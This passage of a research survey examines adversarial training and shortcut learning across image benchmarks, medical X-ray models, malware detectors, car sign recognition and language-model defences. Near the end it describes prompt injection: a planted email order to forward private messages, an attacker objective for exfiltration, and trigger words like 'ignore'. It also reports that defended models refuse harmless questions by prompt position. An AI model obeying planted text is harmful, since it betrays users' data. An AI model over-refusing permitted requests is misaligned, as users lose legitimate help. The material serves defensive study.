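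On CIFAR-10, networks with higher accuracy under attack also had higher clean accuracy on two other sets of photographs, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10. Croce and colleagues did not adjust for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 itself, which was often higher in networks that resisted attacks better. This could explain the whole correlation, and why the result looks more favourable to adversarial training than the ImageNet results. Most of the networks compared were also adversarially trained, so the comparison shows that better adversarial training helps more than worse adversarial training.

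A network in use will also receive pictures that belong to none of its categories, and ideally it should report low confidence on them. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of other objects, house numbers and textures. Confidence scores from networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks separated these from familiar pictures less well than a standard network's did. Networks trained against ℓ2 attacks did about as well as the standard one. On ordinary test photographs, most ℓ∞ networks were underconfident. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 21 percentage points on average, compared with 4 for the standard network. A simple rescaling of the confidence scores removed much of this gap.

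### Accuracy under attack after a shift

Someone may also attack a network while it is processing unfamiliar photographs. Its accuracy on these photographs without an attack doesn't show how accurate it will be on them under attack, so researchers have to measure that separately.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested 706 networks in more than 60,000 evaluations. They took 187 from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves. For each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used four sets of new photographs and 15 common corruptions at five severities. They attacked every shifted image with the kind of attack that the network had trained against. A network's overall score gives equal weight to its mean over the new photographs and its mean over the corruptions. They also tested the networks on unshifted images, using six attacks that the networks had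 not trained against.

The table shows selected CIFAR-10 networks, with accuracy in per cent. BDM, the top-ranked network, trains on additional images from a generative model. HAT is designed to improve the balance between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, and FBF is a fast form of adversarial training that takes little compute. PLAT, from Kireev and colleagues, and CARD-Deck are methods for corrupted images that led a RobustBench ranking for such images.

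| Network | Clean, ordinary images | Clean, shifted images | Under attack, ordinary images | Under attack, shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM, larger network | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| BDM, smaller network | 92.4 | 75.0 | 67.3 | 42.3 |
| HAT | 88.1 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 35.1 |
| FBF | 83.3 | 64.9 | 43.3 | 25.3 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

CARD-Deck is the most accurate network here on shifted images that haven't been attacked, but it is almost useless under attack. Among the adversarially trained networks, a shift hurts accuracy under attack more than clean accuracy. The larger BDM network, for example, keeps 82% of its clean accuracy but only 63% of its accuracy under attack.

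These shifts lowered accuracy under attack by 18 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ training, 20 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 training, and 27 points on ImageNet, averaged over all networks of each kind. In the first group, fog lowered it by 30 points and low contrast by 32. The largest drop, 38 points, came from CIFAR10-R, a set of artistic renditions. In the ImageNet tests, adversarial training had improved accuracy without an attacker most on renditions, so it can improve that accuracy on the same kind of shift that sharply lowers accuracy under attack.

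Li and colleagues observed that the networks with the best scores on ordinary images lose the most under a shift, and saw this as a sign of diminishing returns. The larger BDM network does lose more accuracy under attack than FBF, 26 percentage points against 18. But BDM keeps 63% of its original accuracy under attack and FBF keeps 58%, so BDM's larger loss mostly reflects its higher starting accuracy.

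#### How well ordinary scores predict shifted ones

For most shifts, accuracy under attack on ordinary images predicted accuracy under attack on shifted images, with r² above 0.9. Clean accuracy, measured without an attack, on ordinary images predicted clean accuracy on shifted images equally well. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack didn't predict each other, so a developer can't use clean accuracy to choose a network that will resist attacks after a shift.

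Adversarial training also made accuracy under corruption easier to predict from clean accuracy. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images had almost no linear relation to accuracy under Gaussian or shot noise for standard networks, but r² was about 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. Li and colleagues explained that noise harms standard networks by very different amounts, and that adversarial training narrows these differences by reducing the harm. The figures for standard networks came from other researchers, who had rescaled the accuracies before fitting the line, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

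The prediction was weakest for noise, fog, low contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A. It was weaker still when Li and colleagues left out the poorer networks, which suggests that the networks breaking the trend are mostly good ones. The most striking case is HAT, whose accuracy under attack fell by 46 points with Gaussian noise, compared with an average fall of 9. Across all the benchmark's shifts and unfamiliar attacks, HAT dropped from 22nd place to 57th. Some networks trained with AutoAugment, which had worked well on corrupted images without an attacker, had milder falls of the same kind.

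Another network, HE, rose from 70th place to third because it averaged 46.2% under the six unfamiliar attacks. Its 32.4% on shifted images was typical for a network of its strength.

Developers may be able to estimate the loss without labelled photographs from the new setting, because measuring how often two networks agree requires no labels. Li and colleagues measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer to attacked images. For the two shifts they tried, CIFAR-10.1 and impulse noise, agreement on ordinary images predicted agreement on shifted ones with r² values of 0.99 and 0.95.

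#### A predicted ceiling

Li and colleagues extended their lines to a hypothetical network that makes no errors under attack on ordinary images. The prediction is

slope · 100 + intercept.

Two rows of the table are enough for a rough estimate. From FBF to the larger BDM network, accuracy under attack rises by 27.4 points on ordinary images and 19.1 on shifted ones, a slope of about 0.7. At that rate, a network that reached 100% on ordinary images would reach about 65% on shifted ones. Using all their networks, Li and colleagues predicted 66% for ℓ∞ training and 71% for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, and 43% for ImageNet. In fog on ImageNet, the slope was only about 0.1, so ten more points on ordinary images would add about one in fog.

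These ceilings apply to networks that improve as past ones did. The best CIFAR-10 network scored 71% on ordinary images, so the prediction extends the line nearly 30 points beyond any measurement. A new training method could also produce networks that don't follow the line.

### The same objects with different pixel values

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) found that altering a dataset can greatly change how much robustness adversarial training achieves, even when every object stays recognisable. They trained and tested the network on images altered in the same way, so any difference in robustness comes from the training data and not from an unfamiliar shift at test time.

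They altered CIFAR-10 by pushing each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, away from the middle:

x′ = sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2.

Level p = 2 leaves the images unchanged. At p = 16, a pixel with a value of 0.75 moves to 0.96, which gives the picture strong, saturated colours. With standard training, clean accuracy stayed nearly the same up to p = 16. With adversarial training and the same attack budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 43.2% on the original images to 79.7% at p = 16, and fell to 33.0% at p = 1, which moves pixels towards the middle.

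Brightness had a similar effect. Ding and colleagues replaced each pixel value x with x^γ, a common exposure correction, using γ from 0.6 to 1.4. This changes a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 to a value from 0.66 to 0.38. Standard training gave equal accuracy on all the versions, but the accuracy of adversarially trained networks varied considerably, with and without an attack. A developer whose cameras expose differently from those used for a benchmark may therefore get a different level of protection from the same training method.

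A simple theoretical example shows how this can happen. Suppose an image consists of d random pixel values, and its label depends on whether the first pixel is above 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by ε succeeds only when that pixel is within ε of 0.5, which happens in a share 2ε of images, or 6% for a budget of 8/255. Now rearrange the images with a reversible transformation so that the label depends on whether the average of all the pixels is above 0.5. A perfect classifier still makes no errors on unaltered images. But the average of thousands of random pixels is almost always close to 0.5, and the attacker can move it by ε. The error rate under attack is then at least

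1 − 1 / (4dε²),

which is about 92% for images of CIFAR-10's size.

Ding and colleagues could not fully explain the effect in real images. Saturated pixels are near the minimum or maximum value, which leaves an attacker less room to change them, but the results hardly changed when the researchers let attacks go outside that range. Saturation also moves the categories further apart, yet versions of a handwritten-digit dataset with equal distances between categories still differed in robustness. Whatever the cause, a higher score under attack on one dataset than on another does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on core features.

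### More data, larger networks and diverse pretraining

In experiments by Taori and colleagues, training on much more data was the only method that improved accuracy on several kinds of natural shift, and the gains were small on most test sets. EfficientNet-L2, trained on an additional 300 million images, was 7.5 points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original ImageNet test set. The line fitted to standard models predicted a drop of 8.6 points, so the network was 1.1 points above it. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was slightly below the line. On ImageNet-R, networks trained on extra data were up to 29.1 points above it.

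The number of images alone does not seem to explain these gains. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on between half and a thirty-second of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same. Reducing the number of categories did not change effective robustness either. The team suspected that the variety or quality of the labels might matter. According to *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), researchers later traced most of the unusual robustness of CLIP, the network trained on images paired with text, to the diversity of its training data.

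Diverse pretraining alone does not protect a network from attacks within a norm limit. Even the large ConvNeXt network tested by Kaufmann and colleagues fell to zero accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. A developer who expects both new surroundings and attackers still needs something like adversarial training.

Li and colleagues found that extra data also helps adversarial training, raising accuracy under attack on shifted images by more than the improvement on ordinary images would predict. Artificially generated images worked about as well as real ones. Among the network designs they compared, vision transformers exceeded the accuracy predicted from ordinary images by the most. Adding self-supervised learning to adversarial training made almost no difference to accuracy under attack on shifted images, which was 30.1% with it and 30.2% without it.

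Larger networks also scored higher, but size can do little to close the gap between ordinary and shifted images, as the two versions of BDM show. Under attack, the 70-layer version scored 3.4 points higher than the 28-layer version on ordinary images and 2.1 points higher on shifted ones, and both kept 63% of their accuracy under attack when the images changed. Across all their networks, Li and colleagues found that larger ones did slightly better on shifted images than the trend predicted. Against unfamiliar attacks, larger networks did worse than the trend predicted, because they were much better at resisting the attack they trained on but hardly better at resisting others.

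Accuracy under attack on the standard CIFAR-10 test has risen substantially. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% in 2017, and the leading network in RobustBench reached 66.6% in 2021. Using a different attack, Li and colleagues measured 66.7% for the same 2021 network and 70.7% for BDM, from 2023. On shifted images, however, BDM's accuracy under attack was 44.4%, slightly below the 45.8% that the 2017 network achieved on standard images against a weaker attack.

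## Deployed vision, medical and malware-detection systems

Some systems built for hospitals or for sale have failed because they relied on superficial statistics, so the problem exists outside benchmarks. Finding out what adversarial training would have changed requires testing adversarially trained systems under field conditions, and few such tests exist. The closest are two laboratory studies from 2026 that tested adversarially trained malware detectors on real malware newer than the detectors' training data. Neither study tested a detector in commercial use.

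### Shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained networks in the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. In one of their two datasets, 408 images of COVID-19 patients came from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images came from a single American hospital. Anything that distinguished the two sources therefore predicted the disease. The Allen School (2021), the researchers' computer science school, describes this as worst-case confounding. In the other dataset, all the images came from one region of Spain.

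DeGrave and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 in one direction and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the other. The networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing in the first case and 60% in the second. Simpler models had the same problem, and it persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

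To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers swapped the markers that label the left or right side of the body between a positive and a negative image. The style of these markers differed between the sources. With the positive image's marker, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The estimate for the positive image fell only from almost 100% to about 99%. Both shifts were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the patient's shoulders towards the top of an image also raised the estimate.

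Some shortcuts may also work at new hospitals. The networks could learn to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in both datasets, and either might correlate with COVID-19 in both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance, and warned that a test at an outside hospital cannot by itself rule out shortcuts.

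These were research models, and there is little sign that they harmed patients. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts* reports that several hospitals had installed a similar model, COVID-Net, but that it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research. DeGrave thought such models were rarely or never used clinically.

DeGrave and colleagues used only standard training. There is reason to doubt that norm-bounded adversarial training would have helped, because small pixel changes cannot erase a marker, which is a bright letter on a dark background. Other shortcuts might respond differently. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. Adversarial training makes networks less sensitive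 to fine detail, so it might weaken the sharpness shortcut but leave the contrast shortcut in place. Neither difference appeared in three datasets curated by medical professionals, so choosing those datasets avoids both shortcuts.

Medical researchers sometimes recommend "adversarial training" against shortcuts, as *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* does without defining it. The phrase can refer to a method other than training on altered images, in which a second network learns to predict an image's source from the first network's internal features, and the first network learns features that prevent this. DeGrave and colleagues pointed out that methods of this type can't work under worst-case confounding, because removing information about the source also removes information about the diagnosis.

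### A commercial malware detector misled by irrelevant content

In July 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could make Cylance PROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that uses a neural network, classify known malware as harmless by adding content that did not affect what the malware did. By the researchers' own figures, reported in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives a reported success rate of about 85% and a rate of 50% in Cylance's internal tests. According to the notice, an attacker would need little effort at either rate.

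The product's vendor, BlackBerry (2019), denied that the bypass was universal and said that it affected one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. In response, the company added controls to detect tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It did not describe any of these changes as adversarial training.

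The CERT Coordination Center attributed the failure to over-reliance on specific details of a file, which it considered a common weakness of machine learning. These details were superficial statistics, because they counted as evidence that a file was harmless but adding them didn't make it harmless. The center expected the patch to stop the particular content that the researchers had used, but thought the remaining features almost certainly gave attackers enough to evade detection. It advised security companies to keep using older methods, such as signatures and rules, alongside machine learning.

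### Android detectors trained against realistic changes

A malware author can't change a program as freely as an attacker can change pixels, because the altered program still has to run and do its harm. Many Android detectors represent an app as a long list of yes-or-no features, such as the permissions it requests. A small change to that list may not match any working app, so a norm, which measures only the size of a change, is a poor description of what the attacker can do.

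McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, instead defined the threat model as a fixed set of changes that leave the malware working. They adversarially trained seven kinds of detector with two attack programs. REPLICANT learns a general strategy for choosing changes, while APG, an older program, searches separately for each piece of malware. After 15 rounds of training, they attacked every detector with both programs, giving the programs full access to each detector.

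The table gives percentages averaged over the seven detectors. The F1 score combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column summarises this score over three years of newer apps, without retraining the detectors.

| Training | Success of REPLICANT attacks | Success of APG attacks | F1, first month | F1, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
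| Standard | – | – | 80.4 | 26.7 |
| Against APG | 62.4 | 35.6 | 77.3 | 27.8 |
| Against REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 | 74.8 | 29.5 |

Training against REPLICANT also protected against APG, but training against APG protected much less against REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues explained that APG keeps returning to a small group of changes, whereas REPLICANT tries many combinations while it learns. A simple linear detector trained against APG gained no protection, and both attacks still succeeded about 100% of the time.

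Adversarial training lowered F1 in the first month and slightly raised it over three years. The gain was uneven, as training against REPLICANT improved the three-year score of four detectors and lowered that of the other three. Still, the overall gain is contrary to the prediction that adversarial training makes a model worse under real-world change. McFadden and colleagues attributed the gain to the altered malware, which gave the detectors more varied examples to learn from. Unlike fog or new backgrounds in photographs, changes in malware come partly from attempts to avoid detection, so the altered examples may resemble some later malware.

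#### When attackers gain new options

To test how much the protection depended on the threat model, McFadden and colleagues trained detectors using only half of the available changes. When the attacker had the same half, REPLICANT attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time against detectors trained with REPLICANT. The researchers then gave the attacker the remaining changes, a tenth of the total at a time, and the success rate reached 91.3% once the attacker had them all. Against detectors trained with APG, the success rate rose from 49.5% to 96.1%.

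This strongly supports Gilmer and Hendrycks's premise that adversarial training removes a model's reliance only on features that attacks within its threat model can disturb. The new changes were of the same general type as the old ones and all left the malware working, yet doubling the number of changes removed nearly all of the protection. The result doesn't show that adversarial training made the detectors easier to attack than standard ones, which failed almost every time.

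#### When malware changes over time

Companies usually keep detectors current by having experts label some recent files and retraining on them. McFadden and colleagues simulated this over three years, with 400 newly labelled apps a month. They tested each detector against two REPLICANT attackers, one with full access to its model and one that saw only its verdicts. The table summarises the results over the whole period, in per cent.

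| Detector | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Standard, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarially trained | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarially trained, updated with ordinary apps | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Adversarially trained, updated with ordinary and altered apps | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Adversarial training alone did little to keep the detector accurate as malware changed, and ordinary updates removed some of its protection. With updates that included altered apps, the detector nearly matched the best F1 score and kept attack success below 1%. The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training almost disappeared.

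The near-zero success rates probably overstate the protection, because the attackers in this test kept the strategies they had learned at the beginning while the detectors continued to learn. Real malware authors would adapt too. All the apps also came from one dataset, although its developers designed it to avoid known biases.

### Norm-bounded training on Windows malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares norm-bounded training with training on realistic changes. The detector turns each Windows program into a picture and classifies it with a ResNet-18 network, so an ordinary ℓ∞ attack can change the pixels. However, the resulting picture may not correspond to a program that runs. The realistic attack changes the file itself and keeps it working.

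The researchers trained the detector on malware from March to May 2024. Five times between July and December, they then updated it with 500 labelled files from one month and tested it on the next. Each month, 27% to 50% of the malware families were absent from the month before.

Against the undefended detector, the ℓ∞ attack succeeded every time and the realistic attack 13% of the time. The best norm-bounded training cut the average success rate of the weaker ℓ∞ attack, with a budget of 2/255, to between 2% and 5%, but it did not consistently help against the realistic attack. At false-alarm rates of 1% or 2% on harmless files, nearly all the norm-bounded versions did about as badly as the undefended detector or worse, and a larger budget was no more reliable.

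Training on realistically altered files reduced the success of the realistic attack from 13% to about 5%, but the ℓ∞ attack still succeeded every time. Li and colleagues explained that the ℓ∞ attack spreads small changes over the whole picture, while a realistic attack can change only certain places without breaking the program. Tramèr and Boneh had found a similar mismatch on photographs, where training against ℓ∞ attacks gave only limited protection against ℓ1 attacks, which can concentrate their changes in a few pixels.

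Norm-bounded training also made the detector catch less unaltered malware, by at most 8% with a perturbation limit of 2/255 and by 10% to 16% with a limit of 8/255. Training on realistically altered versions of only the newest malware reduced detection of unaltered malware by at most 4%. Altering the older malware too reduced attack success to about 3%, but the detector then caught 32% to 44% less unaltered malware, and each monthly update took 18.4 hours instead of 15 minutes.

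A developer who had measured only ℓ∞ robustness would therefore have adopted a defence that did not reliably protect against attackers who need a working program. But the undefended detector was already hard to fool with realistic changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector, where norm-bounded training might have had more room to help. The tests also included only malware that all nine versions of the detector caught before the attack, which left as few as 54 files in one month.

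Some earlier evidence is more favourable. *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024) cites a finding that training against changes to a detector's features can also protect against changes to real programs, if the features are rich and well chosen. Pixels in an image of a file may be a poor choice, since one change to the program can alter many of them in ways that a norm doesn't describe.

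### Traffic signs in commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign recognition of a commercial car. Later claims also relied on tests of a single car model. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from popular brands, all from the 2023 or 2024 model year.

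Researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide a sign from a recognition system, and designed a version of each attack with each of two publicly available models. Two of the test cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. The researchers drove each car past each altered sign three times at 5 mph, in sunshine, in an empty rooftop car park.

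In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. In the other two, both involving one car's recognition of stop signs, it worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred from one model to another.

Wang and colleagues suggested that memory in the cars' software was partly responsible. Three of the cars remembered a sign they had seen for one second, even after the researchers hid it for a minute, and forgot it only on driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. If it works 90% of the time at each of 20 independent moments, the chance that it works at all of them is

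0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%.

A car's memory of signs it has already recognised makes it harder to hide a real sign from the car but easier to fool it with a fake one. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks that had scored 50% to 90% by earlier measures succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even with full access to the model. A fake sign needs to be recognised only once for the car to remember it. If the car has a 10% chance of recognising the fake at each moment, the chance that it does so at least once is about 88%.

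However, memory can't explain the differences between the four cars. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and the only car fooled by any attack had memory. The models or other parts of the software must also matter.

The carmakers keep their systems secret, so the results aren't evidence for or against adversarial training. The results show that a model's accuracy under attack can differ greatly from the risk to a driver, because a sign has to fool a camera from many distances and angles, and a car combines what it detects over time. Tests in bright sunshine at 5 mph also don't show what would happen in fog or at night, where adversarial training might itself cause errors.

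### How real attackers behave

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that criminals use the methods common in research on adversarial examples. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, apparently the one described by Vassilev and colleagues. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 web pages, which experts had to check by hand. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

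Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 competition in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winning team submitted last, so the number of attempts doesn't fully measure the effort an attack takes. They argued that real attackers choose the cheapest method that works.

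A company's model is also rarely its only defence. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. The earliest layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many test messages. Few messages reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful.

This evidence is too limited to establish the claim in the paper's title. The database contains only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and the phishing sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. The researchers said they could not yet prove whether or not real attackers compute gradients. Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited their work for the lack of concrete evidence that anyone had used gradients to evade a network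 intrusion detector.

Adversarial training could be useful even if no attacker ever computes a gradient, because a model that withstands a change does so however the attacker found it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try changes at random and keep the most effective ones.

Real attackers make changes outside the limit set in norm-bounded training, which is a harder problem for it. The cropped and blurred phishing images are one example, and most of the doubtful pages were new rather than slightly altered. Hospitals usually have no attacker, and the differences that matter there come from equipment, markers and the way patients stand. Malware authors do face strict limits, but these come from the need to keep the program working. McFadden and colleagues used a threat model closer to these limits, which may be why their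 results are the most favourable to adversarial training.

Even a realistic threat model goes out of date. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often check early versions of their programs against public detection tools and revise them until no tool flags them. Anyone defending a detector with adversarial training would therefore have to keep training it on the changes attackers have started to make, as well as on new malware.

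## Language models trained against malicious prompts

Developers of language models also have to defend against attackers who change their methods. In a jailbreak, a user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model reads while it works. For example, an email that a user asks an assistant to summarise might contain an order to forward the user's private messages to a stranger.

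A norm is of little use for limiting attacks on text, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. The threat model is instead a family of texts. People write them or a program searches for them, and the model learns to refuse or ignore them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe the search for the best planted text as

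x_adv* = argmax E [ A( M(x_user, d, x_adv), d ) ].

M is the model, x_user is the user's request, d is the private information the attacker wants, and x_adv is the planted text. A is 1 if the model's output sends d to the attacker in a working form, and 0 otherwise. E is the average over many requests and pieces of private information, because the attacker can't see either in advance.

In the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, the attack program searches for new attacks at every step, against the model's current weights. Language model developers often train on a fixed set of attacks instead. The model can then rely on any pattern that separates these attacks from the harmless prompts in the same dataset. An attacker who adapts during training can abandon a pattern once the model has learned to detect it. Gilmer and Hendrycks's objection should therefore be strongest for fixed sets.

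### Distracting sentences in 2017

An early example of the problem comes from question-answering systems that are now long obsolete. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia, where each answer is a phrase in the paragraph. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph in four steps:

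1. A program changes important words in the question. A question about ABC's domestic television distribution becomes one about NBC's foreign distribution.
2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. People correct the grammar and discard sentences that contradict the right answer.

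If several sentences remained, the program used the one that led to the worst answer. Sixteen published systems' average F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, but by only 3.4 points when the program picked a sentence at random. Jia and Liang concluded that the systems did not notice when a small change in wording changed the meaning, a weakness similar to the excessive invariance of some image networks.

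They then retrained one system on the original data plus a distracting sentence for every training question. They left out the fourth step, which would have cost too much.

| Test paragraphs | F1, original training | F1, training with distracting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| With distracting sentences | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| With distracting sentences in a new form | 34.3 | 39.2 |

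For the new form, Jia and Liang used different fake answers and put the added sentence at the beginning of the paragraph, and nearly all the protection disappeared. They suggested that the system had only learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers. Because they changed both things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The retrained system still did slightly better than the original on the new form, so the training had done no measurable harm.

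According to *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019), other researchers responded with AddSent-Diverse, a more varied set of distracting sentences meant to stop systems from learning superficial clues.

### Harmless questions that defended models refuse

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models trained to resist prompt injection wrongly refuse harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The experiments covered two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, on Llama-3 and Mistral, two older models with public weights. Both defences fine-tune (further train) a model on a fixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts.

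Li and colleagues expected shortcuts whenever

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z).

Here z is the label of a training prompt x, either "attack" or "harmless", and φ(x) is a surface feature such as a word or a position. I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the attacks in a dataset nearly always come late in the prompt, the model can predict the label from their position, largely without learning to identify what a prompt is meant to achieve.

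The researchers tested for a position effect by joining two harmless questions from the same benchmark in one prompt. The benchmarks were MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model refused.

| Model | Defence | MMLU, first question | MMLU, second question | GPQA, first question | GPQA, second question |
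|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | None | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0 | 90.0 | 14.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| Mistral | None | 2.7 | 2.3 | 24.0 | 16.0 |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4 | 62.2 | 14.0 | 34.0 |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1 | 89.6 | 6.0 | 74.0 |

Llama-3 with StruQ refused 6% of the first MMLU questions and 90% of the second. Its accuracy on the second questions was 5%, compared with 62% for the undefended model. When Li and colleagues put five questions in a prompt, the later a question came, the less likely Mistral with StruQ was to answer it.

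The paper is unclear about whether the undefended models saw the questions one at a time or in pairs. This doesn't affect the main comparison, which is between first and second questions for the same defended model.

Refusing an extra task at the end of a prompt is sometimes correct. A planted instruction can look like an ordinary request added to the end of a document, and the defence is supposed to stop the model from carrying it out. Whether the model should refuse depends on who wrote the request. A model that refuses a user's own second question is relying on where the text appears rather than who wrote it.

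#### Unfamiliar topics

Li and colleagues also claimed that the defences make models worse on topics missing from the defence's training data. They found that average accuracy on MMLU, GPQA and a set of 30 competition mathematics problems fell with both defences, but they did not test topics that the training data did cover for comparison. Five of the six averages they reported also equal the averages from the two-question prompts, so much of the loss comes from the same position effect.

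The first questions alone are a fairer test. On MMLU, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 68% to 60% with StruQ and 55% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 45.5% to about 30% with either defence. Accuracy on GPQA fell by at most six points and rose in one case. Refusals can't account for most of the MMLU losses, since the defended models refused at most 6% of the first questions. The defences therefore reduce accuracy on some ordinary questions, but unfamiliar topics may not be the reason. Llama-3 also wrote much shorter answers with StruQ, which suggests it did less of the step-by-step reasoning that difficult questions need.

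These results support Gilmer and Hendrycks's objection when models are trained on a fixed set of attacks. They don't directly cover training against an attacker that adapts, because neither defence in the study uses such training.

### Words that set off false alarms

Many developers also use a guard model, a smaller classifier that checks text for attacks before the language model reads it. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) found that guard models often treat particular words as proof of an attack. Li and Liu identified words much more common in attacks than in ordinary prompts, such as "ignore", and produced NotInject, a set of 339 harmless sentences that each contain one, two or three of these words. ProtectAIv2, the best public guard model they tested, accepted 86% of ordinary harmless prompts but only 57% of the sentences in NotInject.

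They also trained guard models of their own on different data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Harmless sentences with trigger words | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic collection | 75.2 | 70.2 |
| With attacks in more formats added | 64.3 | 76.0 |
| With harmless sentences built from trigger words also added | 87.3 | 77.4 |

The second row shows the kind of trade-off that Gilmer and Hendrycks predicted. Adding 435 examples in 17 formats, including emails, tables and code, helped the guard model detect more attacks but also made it more likely to raise a false alarm over a trigger word.

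Li and Liu reversed this loss by finding the shortcuts directly. They gave the guard model every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the model flagged was a shortcut. They then had another language model write 1,000 harmless sentences using the flagged tokens, and retrained the guard model from scratch with these sentences included. False alarms fell, and the model detected slightly more attacks. Adding the sentences without retraining from scratch helped much less, raising accuracy on NotInject from 64.3% to only 68.1%. A general method for reducing shortcuts worked almost as well against false alarms as Li and Liu's method, but lowered accuracy on attacks to 65.5%.

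*CAPTURE* (2025) uses a similar remedy for narrower tasks. It trains separate guard models for questions about Python programming, films and stocks, using both attacks and harmless prompts that contain trigger words.

Li and colleagues later tested fine-tuned language models as well as guard models on the 113 NotInject sentences that contain three trigger words. They removed the trigger words only in the tests of guard models. The table gives the percentage of harmless prompts that each system refused or flagged.

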